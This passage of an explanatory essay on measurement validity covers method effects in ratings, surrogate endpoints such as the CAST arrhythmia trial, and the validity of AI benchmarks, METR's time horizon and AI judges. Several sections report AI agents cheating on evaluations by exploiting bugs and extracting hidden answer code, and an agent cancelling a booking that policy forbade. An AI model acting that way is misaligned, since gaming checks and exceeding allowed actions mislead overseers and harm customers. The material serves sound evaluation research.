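| Correct (customer) | (.74) | | | |
| Polite (customer) | **.54** | (.74) | | |
| Correct (model) | .25 | .05 | (.74) | |
| Polite (model) | .05 | .25 | **.54** | (.74) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The two ratings of correctness correlate at only .25, but customers' ratings of correctness and politeness correlate at .54. Sharing a method therefore produces a higher correlation than sharing a trait.

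These figures come from a simple model in which every rating has a variance of 1:

rating = 0.5 × trait + 0.7 × method + error

The method effect might be a general impression. A customer in a good mood, for instance, may give high marks for everything. The trait and method variables each have a variance of 1, correctness and politeness correlate at .2, and the two method effects are unrelated. The correlations are then

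- same trait, different methods: 0.5² = .25
- different traits, same method: 0.5² × .2 + 0.7² = .54
- different traits, different methods: 0.5² × .2 = .05.

If the company had only the customers' ratings, it might conclude that correct replies are usually polite, although the true correlation is only .2.

Campbell and Fiske set out four requirements. Correlations between measures of the same trait should be well above zero, and higher than correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. The ratings meet both of these requirements. They fail the third, which is that correlations between measures of the same trait should also be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods are used, which is hard to judge with only two traits. The ratings contain some information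 about correctness and politeness, but the method accounts for 49% of their variance and the trait for only 25%.

Real data can look worse. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated .74, while the ratings of courtesy correlated only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. That test had a reliability of .28, so it could not have correlated highly with anything. But the gap remains if we correct for unreliability. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities gives about .91 and .27.

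A shared method can also mislead people about theories. In another study, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated .64 in interviews, which might suggest a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to bosses in the interviews correlated −.10 with the same attitudes on a checklist, so there was no good evidence that the study had measured attitudes to bosses.

A method effect, like other irrelevant variance, is a nuisance only for some targets. A company trying to predict which customers will cancel their contracts, for example, may want to measure their general impressions.

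### How often psychologists run these tests

Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because researchers have never tested them in this way and often report only reliability. One example is Rosenberg's self-esteem scale, which dates from 1965 and is still the most widely used measure of self-esteem, although nobody had quantified its construct validity. The article is a commentary, not a systematic survey, but it cites a 2017 review of research practice that also found that reliability was often the only evidence for validity.

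Schimmack wants researchers to estimate how much of a measure's variance comes from its target, which takes at least three independent methods. If people's ratings of their own kindness correlate .40 with their friends' ratings, either set could be much more valid than the other. Suppose researchers also observe the people's behaviour, which correlates .30 with the self-ratings and .48 with the friends' ratings. If the three measures share nothing but kindness, the share of variance in self-ratings that comes from kindness is

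(.40 × .30)/.48 = .25.

The same calculation gives .64 for friends' ratings and .36 for observed behaviour. If friends base their ratings partly on what people say about themselves, the estimate for self-ratings will be too high. According to Schimmack, the limited evidence from multi-method studies suggests about 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid.

Researchers who lack three good methods can sometimes set rough limits on how much of a test's reliable variance reflects its target. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge, that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. At least 16% of its reliable variance is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a relevant laboratory problem, creativity may account for at least 36%, so creativity's share seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is less certain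 because the test and the laboratory problem may share something other than creativity.

In another of Schimmack's examples, mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well each child listened and how organised the child was, as symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Correlations between different people's ratings averaged .42 for the same symptom and .40 for different symptoms. The ratings therefore gave almost no reason to treat listening and organisation as separate symptoms, although both could still be useful measures of one broader problem.

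Part of the difficulty is technical. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) report that the standard statistical model for separating traits from methods often fails to give usable estimates, even on data simulated to fit it. They suggest using several questions for each combination of trait and method to remove random error, then formally testing whether the correlations meet Campbell and Fiske's requirements.

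### Group differences and prediction

If people understand a target well enough to expect two groups to differ on it, they can check whether the groups' proxy scores differ too. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave tested a questionnaire about attitudes to the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Finding the same scores in both groups would have been serious evidence against the questionnaire.

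Cronbach and Meehl point out that a difference between groups can also be too large. Some people attend church reluctantly and others like the church but stay home, so a measure of attitude toward the church should not separate churchgoers from non-churchgoers perfectly. If the target were church attendance, perfect separation would be ideal. Groups also differ in many ways at once, and a test of religious vocabulary would probably separate these two as well.

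Prediction is often more demanding, because the outcome has not happened when people take the test. Cronbach and Meehl cite the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, which compares students' interests with those of people in various jobs. Students who scored high on interest in engineering were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. If they had been no more likely than other students to become engineers, that would have counted against the test.

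The target determines which outcomes a proxy should predict. If a high scorer becomes an enthusiastic but mediocre engineer and stays in the profession, that supports the proxy as a measure of interest but not as a measure of talent. Correct predictions of very different outcomes are stronger evidence than correct predictions of similar ones, because fewer rival explanations fit them all. Even so, a proxy may predict an outcome only because the two share a cause, as stained fingers predict lung damage because smoking causes both.

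### Changing the target

An experiment can help rule out a shared cause. If researchers change the target and nothing else, the proxy should change in the expected direction, which is called sensitivity. If they change something irrelevant, the proxy should stay about the same, which is called stability. Failing either test counts against the proxy. Researchers have to specify the target first, because it determines which changes are relevant. For example, making a reply more polite should raise a score for good manners but not a score for accuracy.

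Both checks matter because a rise in test scores after coaching can count for or against the test. The rise is evidence that the test measures thinking if the coaching also improved pupils' thinking at school, but evidence against this if the coaching taught only exam technique.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, applied these checks to a measure of how much people rely on AI. They define the target as the share of cognitive effort that a user hands over to an AI tool. Software records what the user does and divides it into n steps. For each step that involved AI, a language model then estimates the steps that an average person would have needed without it. This gives a longer imaginary sequence of m steps, and the score is

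(m − n)/m.

For example, suppose a developer finishes a task in 20 steps, 4 of which use AI, and each of those 4 would have taken 6 steps by hand. Without AI, the task would have taken 16 + 24 = 40 steps, so the score is (40 − 20)/40 = .50. If the developer had done one of the four by hand, the task would have taken 25 steps and the score would be (40 − 25)/40 = .375.

To test sensitivity, the researchers replaced 5%, 10% and 20% of the AI-assisted steps in recorded work with the estimated human steps. The average score fell by 6.9%, 9.0% and 12.9%. To test stability, they changed the language model and its reasoning effort, and paraphrased a fifth of the steps. The distribution of scores barely changed.

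The sensitivity check shows that the calculation works as intended, but not that a step is a good measure of cognitive effort. The edits used the same kind of estimated human steps that go into the score, so the arithmetic almost guaranteed that the score would fall. The falls also weren't proportional to the edits. If each AI-assisted step saved about the same number of human steps, replacing 20% of them should lower the score by about 20%. A stable distribution also doesn't guarantee that each person's score stayed the same.

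A separate experiment gives better evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 40 developers to build a small web application in either one hour or four, because earlier studies had found that time pressure makes people rely more on tools. The average score was .451 with one hour and .308 with four (p = .018). The share of code written by AI and the developers' own ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the groups.

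The interpretation of this result still depends on exactly what "reliance" means. The group with one hour used AI in 17 steps and did 132 unaided, while the group with four hours used AI in 18 and did 157 unaided. The difference in unaided steps matters if reliance means the share of the work that people hand over, but not if it means the amount of help they receive. The study also tested only one cause of reliance, and nobody was trying to get a low score.

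### When a better marker meant more deaths

Unlike most people who use proxies, medical researchers can often observe the target if they wait. A surrogate endpoint is a measure that a trial uses in place of an outcome that matters directly to patients. For example, blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and a tumour's response to treatment can stand in for survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

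The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows what can go wrong. After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), which announced the trial's first results, doctors knew these beats were a risk factor for sudden death but didn't know whether treating them with drugs reduced that risk.

The trial tested three such drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that 27 centres began assigning patients in June 1987, and that doctors first gave each patient a drug openly to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only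 those who responded entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they received.

In April 1989, the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the total deaths after an average of 10 months. By cause, they were:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
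|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other deaths | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The investigators continued with moricizine but stopped that part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

This was an unusually direct test of the surrogate, because everyone who received a drug had already shown that it suppressed their extra beats. *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that earlier records of more than 3,000 patients who had taken encainide or flecainide showed no sign of the danger. Deaths are common among people with serious heart disease, so extra ones are hard to notice without a comparison group.

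A drug can improve a marker that predicts survival and still increase deaths. The marker and death may share a cause. If damaged heart muscle produces both extra beats and fatal arrhythmias, suppressing the extra beats leaves the damage in place. That would explain why a drug fails to help, but a drug that increases deaths must also do harm in some other way. Drugs that suppress one abnormal rhythm can provoke another. The arrhythmia deaths in the trial are consistent with this, although the investigators did not establish the mechanism.

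Some made-up figures show how the harm can outweigh a real benefit. Suppose a marker improves in 80% of patients on a drug and 20% on a placebo. Without side effects, 5% of patients whose marker improves die, compared with 15% of the others. The death rates are then

- drug: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%
- placebo: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%.

Now suppose the drug has a side effect that adds 8 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it. The death rate among patients on the drug rises to 15%, higher than on the placebo. Patients whose marker improves are still less likely to die than others on the same treatment, so the marker still predicts survival.

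### Prentice's criteria and the trial-level approach

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a good surrogate. If a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it should have no effect on the target outcome, and a valid test of the first claim should also be a valid test of the second. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, set out the criteria that follow from this. In simplified notation, the first two are

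λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t).

Here λ(t) is the risk of the target event, such as death, at time t among patients who have not yet had it. S is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and Z is the treatment. The first line means that once we know the surrogate, also knowing the treatment doesn't help us predict the risk. The second means that the surrogate helps predict the risk. A third criterion is that any effect of treatment on the surrogate must change the average risk of the target event.

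The made-up drug meets the first criterion only if it has no side effect. With the side effect, 13% of patients whose marker improves on the drug die, compared with 5% of those whose marker improves on the placebo, so knowing the treatment greatly improves a prediction of death based on the marker alone.

The first criterion is hard to establish in practice. A trial, especially a small one, can fail to detect a remaining effect of treatment. Patients with the same marker value may also differ in other ways that affect survival, and randomization no longer balances those differences once researchers select patients by a marker measured after treatment began. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that Prentice's regression test therefore does not justify causal claims. Results can also depend heavily on the analysis. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with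 Causal Mediation*, Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026) applied versions of the criteria to a trial of solanezumab, a drug intended to slow cognitive decline, with amyloid in the brain as the surrogate. The widths of the confidence intervals varied by a factor of up to 17 across reasonable analysis choices.

The trial-level approach uses many randomised trials. For each trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and on the target outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line:

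βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in treatment effects on the target, across trials, that is explained by treatment effects on the surrogate. The individual-level R² instead measures how closely the surrogate and the target are correlated among patients. Extra heartbeats predicted death among patients, but that was no evidence that suppressing them with drugs would save lives. Researchers can also calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a benefit on the target.

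Blood pressure is a good proxy by this standard. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, in which larger reductions in systolic blood pressure went with proportionally larger reductions in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Many surrogates in cancer research are worse. In one review, treatment effects on 52% of the surrogates correlated at .7 or less with effects on overall survival, and only 23% reached .85.

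A strong result for existing treatments may not apply to a new one that works differently. Manyara and colleagues point out that the blood-pressure evidence comes from drugs, so it does not establish whether lowering blood pressure by destroying nerves around the kidneys would bring the same benefits. If a new treatment has a harmful side effect that the earlier ones lacked, the fitted line will not account for it.

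### What regulators and journals ask for

Regulators require more evidence for a surrogate in some uses than in others. The US Food and Drug Administration requires a "validated" surrogate for traditional approval, but allows one that is "reasonably likely" to predict benefit for accelerated approval. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that the agency publishes a table of acceptable surrogates and updates it twice a year. Some later trials have failed to confirm the expected survival benefits or have contradicted them. A JAMA study covered in RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were traditional approvals that extended a drug's uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints.

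Bodies that decide whether a health system should pay for a treatment often want more evidence that a surrogate predicts the final outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement* describes a widely accepted framework with three levels of evidence. The lowest is a plausible biological link, the next is an association among patients, and the highest is trial-level evidence. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence also expects companies to quantify the uncertainty in the link between the surrogate and the final outcome.

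The CONSORT-Surrogate guideline sets out how researchers should report trials that use a surrogate as the main outcome. They should name the target outcome in the abstract, give the evidence that the surrogate is valid for this treatment and disease or state that there is none, and discuss whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harm. They should also report whether they told participants that the trial used a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues could not find a published trial that did this well, so they adapted an example. The guideline covers only reporting, so a trial can follow it and still rely on a poor surrogate.

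### When the evidence conflicts

The arrhythmia trial left little doubt that the theory that suppressing the extra beats would save lives was wrong, at least for these drugs. Nobody had reason to think that the monitors had miscounted heartbeats or that doctors had miscounted deaths. A failed prediction is harder to interpret when nobody can observe the target. The proxy, the theory or the design of the study may be wrong, and Cronbach and Meehl add that the measure used for comparison may be wrong too.

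Suppose the broadband company updates its assistant, and customers' ratings rise while the share of enquiries that auditors mark as resolved falls. The ratings may reflect a friendlier tone, the auditors may have misunderstood a new billing page, or the managers may have been wrong to assume that customers with resolved enquiries are happier. The company can check each possibility separately by changing the tone of some replies but not their content, asking a second team to audit the same conversations without seeing the first team's marks, and interviewing dissatisfied customers whose enquiries were resolved.

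Earlier evidence should affect which explanation people investigate first. If a child scores 135 on an IQ test and three teachers complain that the child is stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would first rule out an error in giving the test, then look for another explanation, such as poor study skills, before doubting the test. This is reasonable for a test supported by a lot of independent evidence, but the same reasoning could be used to explain away every unwelcome result from a bad test.

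Cronbach and Meehl therefore require new data after any change to the test or the theory, because people can usually adjust either one to fit the results that prompted the change. Until then, they would let people use the test only for suggestions that other evidence can confirm. The broadband company could use customers' ratings to choose conversations for auditors to read, but not to decide whether the assistant should handle every billing enquiry.

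## Working out what an existing metric measures

Every test in the previous section needs a named target, but people often inherit a metric that doesn't have one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how well the creators had defined and justified what each benchmark measured.

The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". A small language model then screened out papers that did not fit the review's criteria, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

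Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of these definitions contested, because terms such as "harmlessness" had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) therefore had a widely accepted definition. A contested definition is better than none, since it shows readers which meaning the creators chose.

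Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. The review used a generous standard and counted, for instance, a suggestion by the creators that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared the benchmark with others that measured something similar, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are rough, because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

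Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define the phenomenon they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination (test questions leaking into training data), compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The advice about reused data matters because a human exam may have features that only make sense for humans. For example, students sit the AIME, an American mathematics exam, without calculators. Examiners therefore choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from AIME questions can't show how well a model handles large numbers.

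### Checking a medical exam against hospital records

Medicine is a good place to test a benchmark because hospitals keep records of what doctors decided. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) used such records to check MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams. Researchers often treat a high MedQA score as evidence that a model has medical knowledge.

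For each question, Alaa and colleagues found ten notes from a large academic hospital in which the doctor's assessment or plan included the drug or diagnosis that was the correct answer. GPT-4 answered 71% of the MedQA questions correctly but only 28% of the hospital cases, while Llama 3 answered 54% and 48%. Across the seven models with reported results, the two accuracies correlate at about −.06. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital cases, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about .18. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and all of them are now old, but these results give a hospital no good reason to choose a model by its MedQA score.

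Figures from Alaa and colleagues suggest that a correct answer to a question helps predict how a model will do on the matching cases, although they conclude that it helps little. One model, JSL MedLlama, was right on 49% of the cases that matched questions it had answered correctly. It was right on 37% of all cases, so it must have been right on only about 18% of the others. MedQA results therefore seem to give some information about which topics a particular model knows, even though they failed to show which model would do best on real notes.

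The gap has several possible causes. MedQA offers a list of answers, and the models did worse when the researchers lengthened the list. Hospital notes mention many more medical concepts than MedQA questions do, including irrelevant ones, and more often concern treatment. The matching may also contribute to the gap, because two patients with the same diagnosis can have very different problems. Alaa and colleagues want hospitals to run checks like this on their own records and publish only the results, so that patients' data stays private.

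### What goes wrong when nobody names the target

When a metric has no fixed target, people can interpret the same score in different ways. Alaa and colleagues discuss MedQA as a possible test of diagnostic reasoning in one part of their paper and as a test of medical knowledge in another. Readers could then take a score of 71% as evidence that a model is good at diagnosis, or only that it knows a lot of medicine. Someone can know a lot of medicine and still be bad at diagnosing patients.

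A claim based on a metric is hard to test if people can keep changing what they say the metric measures. Suppose a developer cites a high MedQA score as proof of diagnostic skill, and the model then does badly on hospital notes. The developer could reply that MedQA measures knowledge, while the notes tested reading. If the model next fails a quiz on medical facts, the developer could say that MedQA measures the ability to apply facts. Each reply might be reasonable, but if the developer can answer every possible result this way, no result could refute the claim.

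A single score can also combine several targets. GSM8K is a widely used set of school math word problems, and its creators attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Suppose two models each score 80%. One misreads a fifth of the problems but reasons perfectly about the rest, while the other reads every problem correctly but makes mistakes in its reasoning. Their developers would need to fix different things, but they couldn't learn this from the score alone.

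### A procedure for recovering the target

Someone who inherits a metric can often work out what it measures, or at least rule out some possibilities, in five steps:

1. List the decisions and claims that rest on the metric, and what would have to be true for each of them to be justified.
2. List rival targets, meaning other things that could have produced the same scores.
3. Find cases where the rivals predict different scores.
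4. Test those cases.
5. State the narrowest target that survives.

For AI benchmarks, a few rivals come up repeatedly:

| Rival target | A case that separates it from the claimed ability | Result that favours the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the questions | New questions of the same kind and difficulty | The score falls |
| Skill with the answer format | The same questions without a list of answers | The score falls by more than guessing explains |
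| The judge's taste | Two answers with the same content, one of them more polished | The polished answer scores higher |
| A loophole in the scoring | An agent that does nothing | The agent passes |

It's important to work out in advance how big a change each rival explanation predicts. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It should score about 70%, because a quarter of its guesses will be right on average. Without the options, its score should fall to about 60% because guessing no longer helps. If it falls to 40%, the options must have been helping in some other way, perhaps by letting the model eliminate answers that looked wrong.

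Researchers have found examples of these problems. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, probably because the original questions had leaked into training data. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. Such an agent will pass any task where the right response is to leave the records unchanged, unless the scorer also checks what the agent told the customer.

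The surviving target should cover only tasks, conditions and systems like those already tested. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K generally valid for performance on school mathematics problems, but think its creators need to say more about how this relates to logical reasoning in general. The broader claim may still be true, but anyone who wants to make it has to test it on other kinds of reasoning.

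Sometimes the evidence fits more than one explanation of what a metric measures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that might make AI systems hard to control. One property was situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself. Two studies found evidence for it, but their tests could not distinguish self-knowledge from memorised text. The reviewers rated situational awareness "weakly implausible" in the models of mid-2025. The rating would have been "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and perhaps "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. When the evidence can't separate two explanations, it is better to report both than to choose the more interesting one.

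The procedure can test only the rivals that someone has thought of, so people who doubt the metric should help to write the list.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is one of the best-known measures of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and estimated how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. They found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

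METR's formula for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t is equivalent to

1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in METR's data. With a β of about 0.6, the formula predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 70 minutes, which matches METR's figure for the model's 80% horizon.

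**Decisions and claims.** People have used METR's time horizon to argue that AI is improving quickly, that a model can work alone for 12 hours, that it can take over any task shorter than that, and that AI will soon automate whole jobs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR's chart helped inspire calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

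METR rejects several of these claims. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours are the time a task takes a person, and that AI agents are usually several times faster. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code might need much less time. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, adds that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

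About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. If models scored well because they remembered these tasks, their horizons should fall when METR leaves the tasks out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell much further, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. However, Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and nearly all of the drop came from a few optimisation problems, a type of task the model also does well on elsewhere. Memory is therefore a poor general explanation for the scores, but a handful of tasks can change a model's horizon by 40%.

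**A model's measured horizon can partly reflect its skill at cheating.** METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug or uses a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task as intended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

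Cheating should count as a failure if we want to measure what work the model can do as asked, but as a success if we want to measure whether it can get past an automatic checker. Metavert reports that METR also reviewed other models' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. METR's published horizons therefore depend partly on how well its reviewers detect cheating.

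The horizon is a general score expressed in hours, which uses human time as a scale for how difficult tasks are for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this scale with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and compared it with the human time. Difficulty generally rose with time, but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as the same tenfold gain on METR's chart.

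Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on these tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = .996), and more closely than their own improved horizon estimates did. METR's figures may therefore be better understood as general scores on this set of tasks, expressed in hours. This matters most for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods gave nearly the same success curves.

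**Skill at work that a program can check.** METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a program scores the answers. A model would do well on them whether it was good at long tasks in general or only at those a program can check, so we need other kinds of work to tell which is true. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

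METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count against reading the time horizon as a measure of general ability at long tasks. However, they cover only a few kinds of judgment, and we'd need to know how many human-designed evaluations the same staff would have found useful.

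**The choice of tasks and timings.** In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated time horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and accepts that this slightly changed what it was estimating.

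Many of the human times are also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about the times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

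A model's time horizon measures how many hours a skilled person new to the project would need for the tasks that the model can complete about half the time without cheating. These are self-contained, automatically scored tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used until this autumn. The claim that AI is improving quickly at such tasks is more reliable than any individual horizon, because most errors in the human times affect old and new models alike.

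The evidence does not support giving a model every task shorter than its horizon. Even for the tasks in METR's set, experts disagree about a model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves would up to double the 80% horizons of recent models. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's method ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty.

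### When three evaluators disagree about one conversation

METR can write a scoring program for each of its tasks, but companies that use AI agents to serve customers usually have no list of correct outcomes. Many therefore have an AI judge read each conversation. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a study from November 2026, tested whether such a judge measures the same thing as a benchmark's own score. It used tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop.

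In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The benchmark failed the agent because the final database did not match the correct one. The AI judge read the transcript and passed the agent. A simple trace check identified a forbidden change, because the task called for no change to the database and the agent made one.

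The study covered 2,160 conversations. When the judge, a small model called GPT-4.1 mini, assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's score on only 56.2% of conversations. In most of the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that the benchmark failed, which happened with 929 of the benchmark's 1,007 fails.

To find out what each method measured, two people independently labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the scores. They separately labelled whether the agent handled the task correctly, whether it complied with the policy, and whether it made the right decision about changing the customer's data (termed "commitment" in the study). They then met to settle their disagreements. The table shows how often each method agreed with the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

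| Method | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own score | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| AI judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| AI judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Trace check | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The last row is needed to interpret the others. The judge agreed with people about the task 58.4% of the time, but it would have agreed almost as often by passing every conversation. The benchmark's score contained a lot of information about the task and the commitment. No method did better on policy than always answering "yes".

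If the judge measures whether the agent acted correctly, it should fail conversations with forbidden changes, but if it measures whether the conversation looks successful, it should pass them. Human labellers found 11 forbidden changes, and the judge passed all 11, even with the policy document. The benchmark and the trace check caught all of them. When given longer transcripts, the judge caught one of the 11 without the policy document and none with it.

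GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, did better, but its verdicts depended heavily on its instructions. Without the policy, it passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had labelled correct in every respect, errors that a test using only forbidden changes would have missed.

The trace check has a narrow scope. It missed 25 conversations in which the agent was right to change the data but got the details or the timing wrong. Someone also has to specify beforehand whether each request should lead to a change. The check would be useful for catching forbidden cancellations, but a company would need another method to find an agent that books the wrong flight.

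Policy compliance was hard for people to judge as well. The two annotators agreed on only 65% of conversations at first. After they met to clarify the criterion, they agreed on 74%, but their agreement beyond chance was low (κ = .306). The definition of compliance therefore needs work before anyone can fairly compare methods of measuring it.

The study is limited because it had only eleven forbidden changes, the agents were older models, and the two annotators were the study's author and someone who worked for the same organisation. But the benchmark and the trace check still did better than the judge on task and commitment when the author used only the labels on which the annotators had independently agreed.

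### Can a benchmark be useful without a construct?

Some people will object that a benchmark, like the employer's block test, doesn't need a construct if it ranks models correctly or predicts something useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many AI benchmarks into a single scale without tying it to anything outside them, such as human time.

This objection is sometimes right. Suppose a software company has tried 12 language models and recorded how many of each model's code changes its engineers accepted. In 58 of the 66 possible pairs, the model with the higher benchmark score also had more changes accepted. The company can sensibly use the benchmark to decide which new model to try first, without knowing whether the score reflects reasoning, memory or careful formatting.

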